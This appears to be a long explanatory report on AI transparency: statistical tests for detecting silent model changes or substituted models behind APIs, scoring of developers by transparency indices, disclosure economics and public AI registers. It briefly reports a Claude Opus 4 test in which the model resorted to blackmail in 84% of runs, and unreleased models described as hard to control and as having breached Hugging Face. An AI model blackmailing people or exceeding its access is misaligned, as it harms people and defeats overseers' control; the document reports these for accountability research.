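The study also scored seven hosts, companies that run other developers' models, on four further criteria. Six hosts met three and Fireworks AI met two. Only Together AI publishes how it has quantized each model. Replicate labels every model version with a code computed from its files, so any change to the files produces a different code. These examples show that better disclosure is feasible, although a customer who can only send queries must still trust Replicate to run the version it names.

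One rater assigned all the scores. A co-author checked whether the evidence supported them but did not score the companies independently, so the study doesn't show how often two raters would disagree. The paper also gives inconsistent counts, three and four, of the developers whose changelogs cover behaviour. Much of the evidence dates from around May 2026, and Meta's API was partly behind a waiting list during the study, which may have lowered Meta's score. The finding that no developer completes the chain is more reliable than the totals, because the researchers searched for counterexamples to every score of zero, and a single one would have refuted the finding.

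The scores measure disclosure, so a low score isn't evidence that a company secretly changes its models. Abraham and Bucknall want regulators to specify what response each kind of change requires. A large shift in capability or refusals would require a new evaluation, while a new system prompt or filter would only require an entry in a public log. Current rules, such as SB 53's reference to a "substantially modified" model, are vaguer.

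### Detecting changes from the answers

Outsiders can detect some unannounced changes by sending the same prompts on two dates and comparing the answers. A single different answer proves little because a model's output is partly random, so testers compare how often each answer appears on each date.

Suppose someone asks a model to name a colour ten times in June and ten times in September. In June it answers "blue" nine times and "red" once, and in September "blue" three times and "red" seven times. To see whether chance could explain this difference, the tester repeatedly shuffles all 20 answers and splits them into two groups of ten. About 2% of the shuffles produce a gap at least as large. If the tester reports a change only when this share is below 5%, they will wrongly report a change in an unchanged model at most 5% of the time.

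That limit applies to a single test. A tester who applied the rule every hour could expect up to about 440 false alarms a year from a model that never changed, so continuous monitoring needs a stricter rule.

Chauvin and colleagues' 2025 method uses log probabilities, which some APIs return along with the text. These show how likely the model was to choose each of the leading candidates for the next token. The researchers send the letter "x", average each candidate's log probability on each date, and apply the shuffling test to the gap between the two sets of averages.

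In a trial on 290 altered versions of five open-weight models, the method gave a changed model a higher score than an unchanged one about 91.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Hourly monitoring would cost $0.14 a year at the price of OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Comparing longer written answers reached 67% and would cost $146 a year, while comparing scores on algebra questions reached 88% and would cost $332.

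The researchers then monitored 189 commercial endpoints (each is one model served by one company) for more than four months. They counted a change only if the gap was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average and large in absolute terms. They found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models. OpenAI's 19 endpoints had none and xAI's 14 had one. When asked about earlier suspected changes, two hosts, Lambda and Nebius, declined to give details, though Nebius said it made changes regularly. xAI and Fireworks AI didn't reply.

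Chauvin and colleagues' 2026 method for detecting changes to a model uses only the text it returns, because only 23% of the endpoints they could reach on OpenRouter, a marketplace for model access, returned log probabilities. At the lowest randomness setting, a model normally begins its answer to a given prompt with the same word every time. For some prompts, two first words are almost exactly tied, and both appear across repeated requests. A tiny change to the model's weights breaks the tie, so one of the words stops appearing.

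If the two words are equally likely, the probability that ten answers all start with the same word is 2 × (1/2)^10, or about 0.2%. A tester who takes ten answers on each date and reports a change whenever a word appears on only one date will therefore raise a false alarm at most about 0.4% of the time. If one word has disappeared, the tester will miss the change only if all ten earlier answers started with the other word, which has a probability of about 0.1%.

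In controlled tests, the method for detecting model changes ranked changed models above unchanged ones about 90% of the time, and hourly checks cost $2.20 a year. The closest alternative that used only text cost $67 a year and reached 88%. Daily checks of 53 commercial endpoints over 23 days found eight lasting changes. Together AI's public changelog confirmed one of them, showing that the company had redirected requests for a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters to a different model with 14 billion.

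### Catching a substituted model

With an open-weight model, a tester can compare a host's answers with those of a genuine copy. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) applied this method to 31 endpoints serving Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024, for less than $1 per audit. Eleven gave answers that differed detectably from those of Meta's published weights. In simulations with ten answers per prompt, the test detected alterations such as quantization at a median rate of 77.4%. Every endpoint from Together AI, which Liang co-founded, passed. The researchers disclosed this connection and did not share the work with any of the hosts before publication.

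Honest hosts choose different settings for randomness or repetition and rarely document them, so a difference in answers doesn't prove that a host is cheating. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) first adjusts for differences that affect all of a host's answers, then counts the individual answers that would still be very surprising from the advertised model. The false alarm rate was at most 6.9% for each of 26 apparently honest endpoints.

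Mei and colleagues also simulated a host that secretly sends 10% of requests to a cheaper model. With 200 requests, which cost less than $0.16, their test caught the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. When they adjusted two older tests, including the one from Gao and colleagues, to tolerate the same honest variation, neither ever caught the main substitutes. But in long answers, the new test caught one deployment of the advertised model's previous release at most 7% of the time, even when that release handled a quarter of requests.

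The reliability of a positive result also depends on how many hosts substitute models. If one host in 20 does, and a test flags 70% of those hosts and 7% of honest ones, only about a third of the flagged hosts will have substituted models.

A dishonest host may also recognise test queries and use the genuine model only for those. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) therefore designed the test in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* to avoid obvious query patterns. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) found that tests based on text alone withstand some kinds of evasion but not others, and that log probabilities give stronger guarantees where hosts provide them.

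### What a change means for safety

None of these tests measures safety. An alarm could mean that a host has installed new chips or that a developer has removed a safeguard, and the method based on log probabilities doesn't show which. The size of the difference is only a rough guide to its importance. When Gao and colleagues compared pairs of Llama deployments, the statistical distance between the two deployments' answers accounted for about 39% of the variation in the gap between their coding accuracies.

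The absence of an alarm also provides little reassurance. A developer could switch off its filter for questions about biological weapons without affecting the answer to the letter "x". Monitoring the public API also wouldn't have revealed that Anthropic's contractors were using its models without such filters for eleven months. And since outsiders have no genuine copy of a closed model, they can show at most that it hasn't changed since their first test. The change that mattered may have happened before then.

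To learn about safety, a tester has to choose a behaviour and measure it. Richter, He and colleagues (2024), in *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, had software rate the toxicity of models' answers before and after a change, then compared the ratings. Their test works like a series of bets, starting with a stake of 1, that the new ratings will differ from the old ones in the way that earlier data suggest. If nothing has changed, the chance that the stake will ever reach 20, which would be a false alarm, is at most 1 in 20, however often the tester looks. A tester can also set a tolerance so that small shifts don't count.

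The researchers fine-tuned three open-weight models to remove their safety training. Using up to 2,000 answers, the test detected even the least altered versions of Llama 3 almost 80% of the time, with a false alarm rate below 5%. But it detects only changes in the behaviour it scores. If it scores politeness, for example, it could miss that a model has become much more helpful to hackers.

### Stronger models inside the companies

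Published tests can also be a poor guide to what a company uses internally. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cites more than two dozen sources who say that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. The sources say these models were difficult or impossible to control in internal tests, and that many employees no longer believe the models can be released safely. They also say that staff are debating whether to keep future models for internal use only, and that some think the companies should stop training new ones.

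The article's sources are unnamed, and it gives no test scores that would show how large the gap is. But some of the evidence is public. A mathematician at Anthropic used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years. Unreleased models also breached Hugging Face, and scores from such models raised METR's estimate of how much Anthropic's progress had sped up.

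OpenAI told Mills that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. An Anthropic spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might slow down or hold back. A model that writes a company's code or runs its experiments can do damage even if no customer ever uses it, as the Hugging Face breach showed. Outsiders can't query such a model or monitor it for changes, and they may never see a system card, since SB 53 requires transparency reports only for released models.

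## Scoring developers by what they publish

Reading one developer's safety reports closely can take days, and few people have time to do it for every company. An index summarizes such documents in scores or tables that cover many developers. Its makers write a list of questions, search public documents for the answers and publish the results. Most questions are about whether a company has disclosed something, so the scores mainly measure openness, though readers often take them as ratings of safety.

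### From document to score

The Foundation Model Transparency Index has appeared three times since 2023. (A foundation model is a general-purpose model that others can build products on.) The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators worth one point each. Of these indicators, 34 concern the data, computing power and other resources behind the model, 30 concern the model and its release, and 36 concern its use and the company's policies.

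The researchers asked 23 companies to report on their own practices, and seven agreed. They compiled reports on six others from public documents and left out the remaining ten, including Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia. Two team members then scored every indicator independently and agreed 89.4% of the time. Two raters awarding points at random at the same rate, about 31%, would have agreed about 57% of the time. The team settled the disagreements by discussion and sent each company its draft scores. The companies' replies raised the scores by an average of 9.7 points.

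To earn the point for indicator 50, a developer must name the outside organisations that tested the model before release and disclose the terms of the testing, such as who controls publication of the results, and any payment. Anthropic's documents on Claude 4 name several testers, including Apollo Research, Deloitte and the British and American government institutes for AI safety. But the raters found no such terms and gave Anthropic a zero, according to the *Anthropic Transparency Report* from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models. Indicator 51 covers whom the developer contracted to evaluate risks, and the raters accepted much the same list of names and awarded the point.

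Eight indicators, on matters such as outside testing, safeguards, protection against theft and risk thresholds, give full credit to a developer that says it has done nothing. Anthropic reported work in all eight areas and got six points, two fewer than if it had done nothing and said so. It missed the point on indicator 50, for example, but would have earned it by stating that nobody outside the company had tested the model.

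Weighting the indicators equally also affects the ranking. Writer, a company that sells AI to businesses, scored roughly twice as many points as OpenAI overall, partly because it disclosed the computing power, energy and water it used for training. On the ten indicators about risks and safeguards, OpenAI earned seven points and Writer four. A reader who cares mainly about those topics would rank OpenAI higher.

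### The latest results

The 13 companies averaged 41 points out of 100. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and the image company Midjourney each scored 14. Twelve companies published tests of their model's capabilities when they released it, but only four published tests of its risks. Three reported how well their safeguards worked.

The average was 58 in 2024, but the drop may overstate how much more secretive companies became, because Wan and colleagues had replaced 55 of the indicators, often to set a higher standard, and kept only nine unchanged. The share of companies agreeing to submit reports also fell from 74% to 30%, according to the project's results page, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). Still, some companies did stop disclosing information they had shared before. AI21 Labs, for instance, disclosed its training compute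 in 2024 but not in 2025.

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) covers 30 AI products that carry out tasks, such as browsing the web or editing files, with limited human involvement. The researchers filled in 45 fields for each agent, using public information up to the end of 2025 and correspondence with developers, but didn't combine the fields into a score. They found no public information for 135 of the 240 safety fields across all agents, and developers disclosed no internal safety results for 25 of the 30 agents.

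Thirteen of the agents have what the researchers call frontier levels of autonomy. The AI Agent Index's *Further Details* lists published safety evaluations of the agent itself, not just the underlying model, for only four of these: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use.

The third index, the *AI Safety Index* (2026), comes from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI. For the July 2026 edition, staff gathered evidence on nine companies under 37 indicators from public documents and a survey of the companies. Seven experts then graded each company in six areas, such as risk assessment and current harms, and chose for themselves how much weight to give each indicator. The final scores are averages of their grades, on a scale where a C is 2.0 and a B is 3.0. Anthropic came first with 2.66, a C+, and xAI, DeepSeek and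 Mistral failed.

Experts can consider things that a yes-or-no question misses, such as whether a published policy has any force. But the institute keeps the individual grades confidential, so readers can't tell how far the experts disagreed. If their grades for a company typically differed from the average by 0.7, chance could shift that average by about 0.26, which is close to OpenAI's 0.27 lead over Google DeepMind.

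### What a missing document means

When a developer has published nothing about a test, it may not have run the test, or it may have run it and kept the results private. Bayes' rule gives the chance of each. Let r be the share of developers that run the test, and p the share of those that publish it. Then

chance that a silent developer ran the test = r(1 − p) / (1 − rp)

The absence of a published test result is stronger evidence that a developer never ran the test when developers that run that kind of test usually publish it. Suppose that half of developers run a test and 70% of those publish the result. Out of 100 developers, 35 publish, 15 run the test without publishing, and 50 never run it. Of the 65 that don't publish, 15 ran the test, so learning that a developer hasn't published lowers the chance that it ran the test from 50% to about 23%. If only 20% of those that ran the test published,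 the chance would fall only to about 44%.

Developers are also more likely to publish good results than bad ones. Suppose two thirds of tests go well, and developers publish 90% of good results and 30% of bad ones, which is still 70% overall. Before anyone looks for a document, a developer has a 33% chance of having a good result and a 17% chance of having a bad one. If it has published nothing, the chance of a good result falls to 5%, but the chance of a bad one rises only to 18%, because most developers that publish nothing in this example have no result.

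Researchers can ask companies directly to learn how much they have left out of their public disclosures. When Stanford's team asked companies for reports in 2024, the companies published new information on an average of 16.6 indicators. If all of it earned points, the average score without it would have been about 41, and asking filled more than a quarter of the gaps. Some of the new information was innocuous, such as several companies' clarification that they did not use human labour to create training data. The figure may not apply to the companies that refused to take part, since they may have had more to hide.

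Raters sometimes miss public documents. For the six companies that did not write their own reports in 2025, Wan and colleagues had an AI agent repeat the human team's search. On average, the agent found relevant information that people had missed on 13 indicators per company, and people found information that the agent had missed on eight. The team used both sets of findings, but a single search would have left a lot of public information recorded as undisclosed.

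The AI Agent Index distinguishes between "None found", for a lack of public information, and "None", for a confirmed absence. This is useful, but the developers of only four of the 30 agents sent substantive comments, so few of the gaps have been checked thoroughly. The count of empty fields has also changed, with 198 out of 1,350 in the University of Cambridge's February 2026 announcement, *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*, and 227 in the paper. The announcement reports the largest share of missing safety information for browser agents, while the paper reports it for business agents.

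An empty safety field is not always a bad sign. One of the eight safety fields is for known incidents, and Staufer and colleagues found incidents or security concerns for eight agents. The other 22 agents may account for up to 22 of the 135 empty safety fields, and some of those agents may have had no incidents.

### Why companies stay silent

Sanford Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981) and Paul Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) explain when a seller's silence reveals bad news. Suppose five developers have had their systems tested, with scores of 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100. If nobody publishes, buyers assume that each system is average and value it at 60, so the developers with 80 and 100 can do better by publishing. Buyers then value the remaining three at 40, so the developer with 60 publishes too. The last two now average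 30, so the developer with 40 also has a reason to publish. Only the developer with 20 is still silent, and buyers can work out its score.

This result requires that publishing itself does developers no harm, that developers can't lie about their scores, that buyers know every developer has a score, and that buyers draw the right conclusion from silence. Robert Verrecchia relaxed the first condition in *Discretionary Disclosure* (1983). Suppose, in the example, that publishing harms a developer by the equivalent of 25 points, perhaps because it helps rivals. The developers with 80 and 100 still publish. The one with 60 would be left with 35 if it published, so it stays silent and buyers value it at 40. Buyers therefore can't tell whether a silent developer is mediocre or terrible.

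Ronald Dye relaxed the third condition in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985). Suppose publishing is free again, but half of all developers have never run the test, and buyers can't tell which. Developers with scores of 60 or more publish, while those with 20 or 40 stay silent and pass as untested. Buyers value a silent developer at about 51, assuming untested systems are as good on average as tested ones. About 29% of the silent developers are hiding a poor score.

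Both explanations plausibly apply to AI. Anthropic told Stanford CRFM that its data sources, training compute and costs were proprietary. Wan and colleagues suggest that copyright lawsuits discourage companies from describing their training data, and that disclosing their products' risks could expose them to lawsuits from people those products harm. A company's silence about its data may therefore have little to do with safety. IBM earned every point on the resources behind its model, so full disclosure is possible. But IBM may have had less to lose, since it put the model's cost at about $10 million, far less than the leading developers spend.

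Dye's explanation fits safety tests particularly well, because outsiders rarely know which tests a developer has run. A developer could remove that uncertainty by listing its tests, even if it kept the results private. This is also a good reason for the index to give a point to a company that admits it had no outside testers. The admission is bad news about the company, but it makes other companies' silence easier to interpret.

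### Statements with legal consequences

The theory also assumes that developers can't lie, which is more realistic for some documents than for others. Before a company sells shares to the American public, it must file a registration statement, as Anthropic did in 2026. If the statement contains an important falsehood, or misleads by leaving out a fact, people who bought the shares can sue, generally without having to prove that the company meant to deceive them. To sue over a false claim in a blog post, investors usually have to show that the company knew the claim was false or was reckless about it. Customers who own no shares can't use these rules.

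Specific facts in a filing therefore deserve more trust than the same facts in a blog post, and an omission from a filing is more informative. General warnings are much weaker evidence. Lawyers have good reason to list every risk they can think of, so a warning that a company's models might cause serious harm doesn't show that the company expects them to. Filings also cover what matters to investors, so a fault that harms some users but hardly affects the company's finances may never appear in one.

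California's SB 53 prohibits developers of the largest models from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, including in blog posts, unless they made the statements in good faith and the statements were reasonable at the time. The ban makes lying riskier but doesn't cover more ordinary failures.

### Do the indices agree?

Eight developers appear in both the Future of Life Institute's index and Stanford's. The table gives their scores in the first and their order in the second.

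| Developer | AI Safety Index score, July 2026 | Rank among these eight in the Transparency Index, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | 1 |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | 3 |
| Google | 2.01 | 2 |
| Meta | 1.32 | 5 |
| Alibaba | 0.87 | 6 |
| xAI | 0.65 | 8 |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | 4 |
| Mistral | 0.33 | 7 |

The rank correlation is 0.79, where 1 means identical orders and 0 means no relationship. Most of the agreement comes from the top three, which are the same in both rankings. Among the other five, the correlation is 0.2. DeepSeek moves the most, probably because it earned points in Stanford's index for publishing technical details of its models, while the institute's experts marked it down for having no safety framework. The Silent Updates scorecard, which covers how developers document changes to their models, gives a different order again, with OpenAI first on points and Meta last.

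Agreement between indices is also weaker evidence of safety than it looks. Information sharing is one of the six areas the Future of Life Institute grades, and its experts rely heavily on public documents to grade the other five. A company that publishes a lot will therefore tend to do well in both indices whether or not its systems are safe.

### Do high scores predict safer systems?

None of the three indices reports a test of whether companies with high scores go on to have fewer failures. Such a test would need failure rates adjusted for how much people use each system, and these are rarely available. The sample would also be small. With 13 developers, even a correlation of 0.5 between scores and failure rates could easily be due to chance.

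The available examples don't show a clear pattern. Claude Code is the only agent with public information in all eight safety fields, while Manus is tied for last with one. Both are on the AI Agent Index's list of agents with known incidents or security concerns. Popular products attract more security researchers, so more of their faults come to light. Openness can also make a company look worse. Anthropic has the top score in the institute's index, and the public learned from its risk report that its filters had been off on contractor platforms for eleven months. A more secretive company might have had the same problem without the public finding out.

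A common defence of these indices is that they measure accountability rather than safety. Wan and colleagues present transparency as a public good that helps others govern companies and reduce harm, and the trade publication eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) notes that the institute's grades don't certify how safely any model performs in use. For example, Anthropic earned credit under an indicator for publishing risk evaluations by disclosing in its Claude 4 report that Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in 84% of the runs of one test scenario. The result is worrying, but publishing it gives outsiders a figure against which to judge later models.

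Indices can also prompt companies to disclose more. An earlier study found that 11 of the 16 companies that had promised the White House they would protect their models from theft had published nothing about how they did so by the end of 2024. In the 2025 Transparency Index, 8 of 13 companies described their measures, some of them because the researchers had asked.

This defence is more convincing for some indicators than for others. Anthropic objected that naming the companies from which it licenses data "does not necessarily make the development more responsible", and that information seems unlikely to help someone judge whether Claude is safe, though it would help a newspaper find out whether Anthropic had paid for its articles. The defence is also less convincing for the Future of Life Institute's index, which grades companies on safety and includes results from safety benchmarks. The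 index's reviewers considered companies' stated commitments an unreliable guide to what they do.

Companies can also tailor their disclosures to the index. Five large developers in the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, all ranked in the middle of Stanford's index. Wan and colleagues suspect that these companies want to avoid a very low score but see little benefit in a high one. If so, they will tend to disclose whatever is easiest, and a hospital choosing a system would learn more from the few indicators relevant to its decision than from the total score.

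## Using public registers to find where AI is deployed

Developers' documents rarely show who uses their systems. If a city council buys software to flag suspicious benefit claims, residents are unlikely to learn of it from a system card, but they may find it in a public register.

A register entry usually names the system and the organisation that runs or sells it, and gives its purpose and some indication of risk. In the Dutch government's Algorithm Register, for example, the health inspectorate describes NiZo, a system that helps it decide which new healthcare providers to look at first. The entry lists NiZo as "in use" under the category "impactful algorithms" and mentions a data protection assessment. NiZo is a decision tree based on business rules, so many people wouldn't call it AI.

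A register entry is strong evidence that a system exists and who runs it, because an agency has little reason to invent one. It is weaker evidence of how the agency uses the system today, since the entry may be out of date. It is also weak evidence of risk if the agency chose the risk category itself.

### The main registers

| Register | Latest count | What one entry covers |
|---|---|---|
| US federal inventories | 3,611 (2025) | One use of AI by an agency |
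| UK algorithmic transparency records | 136 (August 2026) | One tool used by a public body |
| Dutch Algorithm Register | 1,450 (June 2026) | One algorithm or a group of them |
| Chinese generative AI filings | 1,245 services and 955 applications (October 2026) | One service, or one application built on a filed service |
| US list of AI medical devices | 1,614 (September 2026) | One authorised device |
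| EU database of high-risk systems | Duties start in December 2027 | One high-risk system |

US federal agencies have to report how they use AI. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) lists 3,611 uses at 56 agencies in 2025, up 105% from 1,757 uses the year before. ExecutiveGov's *Federal AI Use Cases Surge Past 3,600 as Agencies Scale Adoption* gives the 2024 figure as 2,133 uses at 41 agencies, which makes the rise 69%. By that count, the average per agency rose by only 24%, although the agencies that joined may be small and pull the average down.

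NASA reported 425 uses, up from about 18, and accounts for roughly a quarter of the overall increase. It probably didn't start 400 AI projects in a year, so some of the growth must come from better reporting. Valerie Wirtschafter, who analysed the inventory for the Brookings Institution, told FedScoop that the overall rise was probably due to both new uses and better reporting, and also named NASA as a factor.

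Most of the uses in the inventory are still pilots or at an earlier stage, so an entry doesn't prove that an agency relies on the system. Some very common uses also have no entry. Under the White House Office of Management and Budget's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025), agencies certify ordinary commercial AI products on a form instead of listing each use, unless the use is "high-impact". A chatbot that every employee uses may therefore be missing from the inventory.

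UK government departments must publish a record for each algorithmic tool within the scope of a national standard. *UK Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, reported 125 records in spring 2026. Tesseract Academy's *Algorithmic transparency corpus*, an unofficial copy of the collection, later contained 136 records from 73 public bodies. Departments met a promise to publish records by the end of 2025 for every in-scope tool they had identified by March of that year. The promise didn't cover tools they had overlooked or the tools of public bodies attached to them. The US inventory is about 27 times as long, but the rules differ so much that this is very weak evidence of which government uses more AI.

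The Dutch register grew by 40% in eleven months, and 513 organisations had joined by June 2026, according to the Algorithm Register's *Dashboard* (2026). The number of entries an organisation publishes partly reflects its diligence, so it is not a reliable measure of how many algorithms the organisation uses. For example, the small municipality of Asten has published 13 entries, while Maastricht, with about seven times as many residents, has joined but published none.

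In China, companies must file generative AI services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. Applications that call a filed model go through a simpler local registration. The Cyberspace Administration of China publishes the latest totals in *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), where it also tells providers to display the name and filing number of the model they use. Outsiders can therefore trace a Chinese product to the model behind it, which is often impossible elsewhere. China has a separate filing system for algorithms, and Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026) explain in *Cybersecurity 2026* that a generative AI product must go through both. Adding the two lists would therefore count many products twice.

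In September and October 2026, registered applications grew by 31% and filed services by 12%. This may mean that companies increasingly build on existing models, or that local regulators were catching up with products already in use. ABC Color's *China eleva a 1.245 los servicios de IA generativa registrados en el país* (2026) cautions that the totals do not match the number of models or companies.

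Filings also show where companies are, which may not be where people use their products. Beijing had more than 200 registered models in January 2026, about 30% of the national total, according to the Beijing government's *Beijing Ranks First Nationwide in Both AI Model Registration Quantity* (2026). Its leading models had 1.439 billion registered users, more than China's population, so many people must have several accounts and most users must live outside the city.

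The EU's AI Act provides for a public database of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants or assesses creditworthiness. Police and border systems will go into a section that the public can't read. According to the National Law Review, the July 2026 amendment postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as machinery. Until those duties apply, a high-risk system may be in use without appearing in the database.

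### What 903 medical devices can show

The best-studied register is the list of AI-enabled medical devices kept by the FDA, the US medical regulator. IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026) counts 1,614 entries after the September 2026 update. Each entry has a submission number, which researchers can use to find the public documents on the FDA's decision and study the evidence behind the device.

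RAPS (2025), a professional society for regulatory specialists, reports on a study by Siontis and colleagues of all 903 devices on the list up to the end of August 2024. Of these, 877 (97%) came through the 510(k) route, in which the maker shows that a device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. Radiology accounted for 692 devices (77%) and cardiology for 91 (10%). In almost a quarter of the submissions, the public documents stated that no clinical performance study had been done. A hospital therefore can't take authorisation as proof that a device has been clinically tested.

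A later study classified every device authorised up to the end of 2025 and found that growth was still concentrated in specialties that rely on images, according to AuntMinnie's *Radiology dominates thirty years of FDA AI device approvals*. This is good evidence about authorised devices but not about medical AI in general. The FDA regulates only some of the AI used in health care, as the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) explains. Billing software, for example, generally needs no authorisation, so it won't be on the list however many clinics use it. The list also doesn't show how many hospitals use a device or whether it has harmed anyone.

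The FDA's *AI-Enabled Medical Devices List* is incomplete even for authorised devices. The FDA identifies devices mainly by AI-related terms in their public summaries, so the list can miss a device whose maker doesn't use them. The list can also be months out of date. Lenz (2025) notes in *FDA's Latest Lists for Digital Health Technologies* that the FDA had not updated it between September 2024 and July 2025.

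### What auditors and officials found missing

A few registers can be checked against agencies' own counts of their algorithms. A Dutch parliamentary paper in Officiële Bekendmakingen, the official record, gives figures for two agencies. Customs had identified 48 impactful algorithms and published descriptions of all of them. The tax office had identified 84 but dealt with only 39, which it grouped into 35 entries. It therefore had fewer entries than customs, despite having identified nearly twice as many algorithms. Some of its remaining algorithms may never appear in the register because it dropped them before using them.

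*Maar transparantie is wel mogelijk* (2024), by the campaign group Open State Foundation, estimated far lower coverage for the Dutch government as a whole, at 2% of impactful algorithms after two years. That figure depends on an estimate of how many such algorithms exist, and the register has grown a lot since. But the agencies' own figures are probably too favorable, since an agency can't count algorithms it hasn't identified.

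American auditors have found similar problems. GAO, which audits the federal government for Congress, reviewed the inventories of 23 civilian agencies and told 15 of them to add required information and align their data with the guidance. In 2026, New York State's comptroller found that New York City still had no complete inventory of its agencies' AI tools and relied on the agencies to report them (Route Fifty, *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance*, 2026). A city spokesperson replied that the latest annual report had documented a record number of tools, but that doesn't show the list is complete.

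In China, enforcement campaigns provide some evidence of AI products missing from the official filings. Mondaq's *2025年中国人工智能治理的关键进展* describes a 2025 campaign against unfiled models and other violations, during which platforms in Shanghai took down more than 2,700 AI agents. Merits & Tree's *人工智能月刊* (2026) reports that by July 2026 the regulator had acted against over 14,000 products in a further campaign, more than six times the number of services and applications on the official lists. But the regulator can also act against products that break content or labelling rules, so the number that failed to file as required may be much smaller.

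### Estimating the total from two lists

A second list can help where nobody has inside information. In capture-recapture, a method for counting animals, biologists mark and release some fish, then later check what share of a second catch has marks.

Suppose a register has 200 AI systems, and journalists have independently compiled a list of 100, of which 20 are also in the register. The register therefore contains 20% of the systems that the journalists found. If it contains the same share of all systems, its 200 entries are 20% of the total, so there are 1,000 systems. In general,

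estimated total = entries on list A × entries on list B / entries on both

The two lists together contain 280 different systems, so about 720 of the estimated 1,000 are on neither. With only 20 systems on both lists, the 95% interval for the total is roughly 700 to 1,500, accounting only for chance.

The method assumes that a system on one list is no more likely than any other to be on the second. This is rarely true of AI systems, because prominent ones are easier for everyone to find. Suppose there are 1,000 systems, 200 prominent and 800 obscure. The register includes 60% of the prominent systems and 10% of the obscure ones, while the journalists find 30% of the prominent systems and 5% of the obscure ones.

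| | Prominent | Obscure | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| True number | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |
| In the register | 120 | 80 | 200 |
| On the journalists' list | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| On both | 36 | 4 | 40 |
| Estimated total | 200 | 800 | 500 |

The lists are as long as before, but the overlap has doubled, so the estimate is half the true number. Estimating each group separately gives the right answer if the researcher can tell which systems are prominent and the lists are independent within each group. The estimate for obscure systems would still be very uncertain because it depends on four matches.

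If a system on one list is k times as likely as the average system to be on the other, the estimate will be the true total divided by k. In this example, 20% of the systems in the register are also on the journalists' list, compared with 10% of all systems, so k is 2. But k can be below 1 if journalists mainly look for systems that the government has failed to register, because they will then find few registered ones. If the overlap were 5 systems, the estimate would be 4,000.

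Researchers also have to recognise when two entries describe the same system. If an agency groups several algorithms into one entry, as the Dutch tax office did, researchers may miss some matches and overestimate the total. The estimate excludes secret systems that could never appear on either list.

### Hiring software in New York City

New York City's Local Law 144 has applied since July 2023. Employers that use certain automated tools in hiring or promotion must get an annual bias audit from an independent auditor, post a summary of the results online and notify applicants. The city keeps no central list of these audits, so researchers have to search employers' websites one by one.

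The law covers a tool only if it "substantially assists or replaces" human judgement, which means the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other factors, including a person's decision. Two companies can therefore use identical software with only one being covered. Each employer decides for itself whether the law applies to it.

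In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 students search for audits and notices from 391 employers in late 2023, spending up to 30 minutes on each. They found 18 audits and 13 notices. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city, 14 (about 5%) had posted audits.

Readers can't tell from a missing audit whether an employer broke the law or whether it uses hiring software. The employer may have no such software, may have decided that the law doesn't cover it, or may still be looking for an auditor. It may also have hidden an unfavorable audit, or posted one where the students didn't find it. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". Of 26 employers that answered follow-up emails, 23 said the law didn't apply to them, two supplied audits that the search had missed, and one said it used automated tools elsewhere but avoided them for jobs in the city.

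The 5% is therefore not a compliance rate. If only covered employers post audits, then

compliance rate = share of employers with audits / share of employers covered

The compliance rate depends on what share of these employers the law covers, which nobody outside the companies knows. If it covers 10% of them, about half of the covered employers comply, but if it covers 50%, only about one in ten does.

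Published audits may also make the tools look fairer than they are. Their main measure is the impact ratio, a group's selection rate divided by that of the group with the highest rate. If a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.8. American regulators use 0.8 as a rule-of-thumb threshold, and a lower ratio can help someone suing for discrimination. Only nine of the 386 ratios that Wright and colleagues collected were below 0.8. Yet people in the audit industry said in interviews that many tools, perhaps most, have ratios below 0.8, and that some clients had paid for audits and then declined to publish them. One employer had taken down an audit with ratios below 0.8 before the study began.

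For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues spent hundreds of hours collecting 116 audits published by November 2024. They found audits for about 2% of Fortune 500 companies, and showed that missing demographic data could hide many ratios below 0.8. If 20 more people had applied in the example above without stating their sex, and all were women whom the tool rejected, the true ratio for women would be 0.67. Some companies also replaced old audits with new ones at the same web address, so a later search would not find the earlier results.

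Capture-recapture doesn't solve the problem here. A month after the law took effect, Wright and colleagues had found 19 audit reports, and civil society groups later compiled an almost identical list. With that much overlap, the method would give an estimate of almost no missing audits, but it would leave out audits that employers keep private, which can't appear on either list. The lists also aren't independent, because researchers searching online tend to find the same documents, and Gerchick and colleagues checked their list against those of other researchers.

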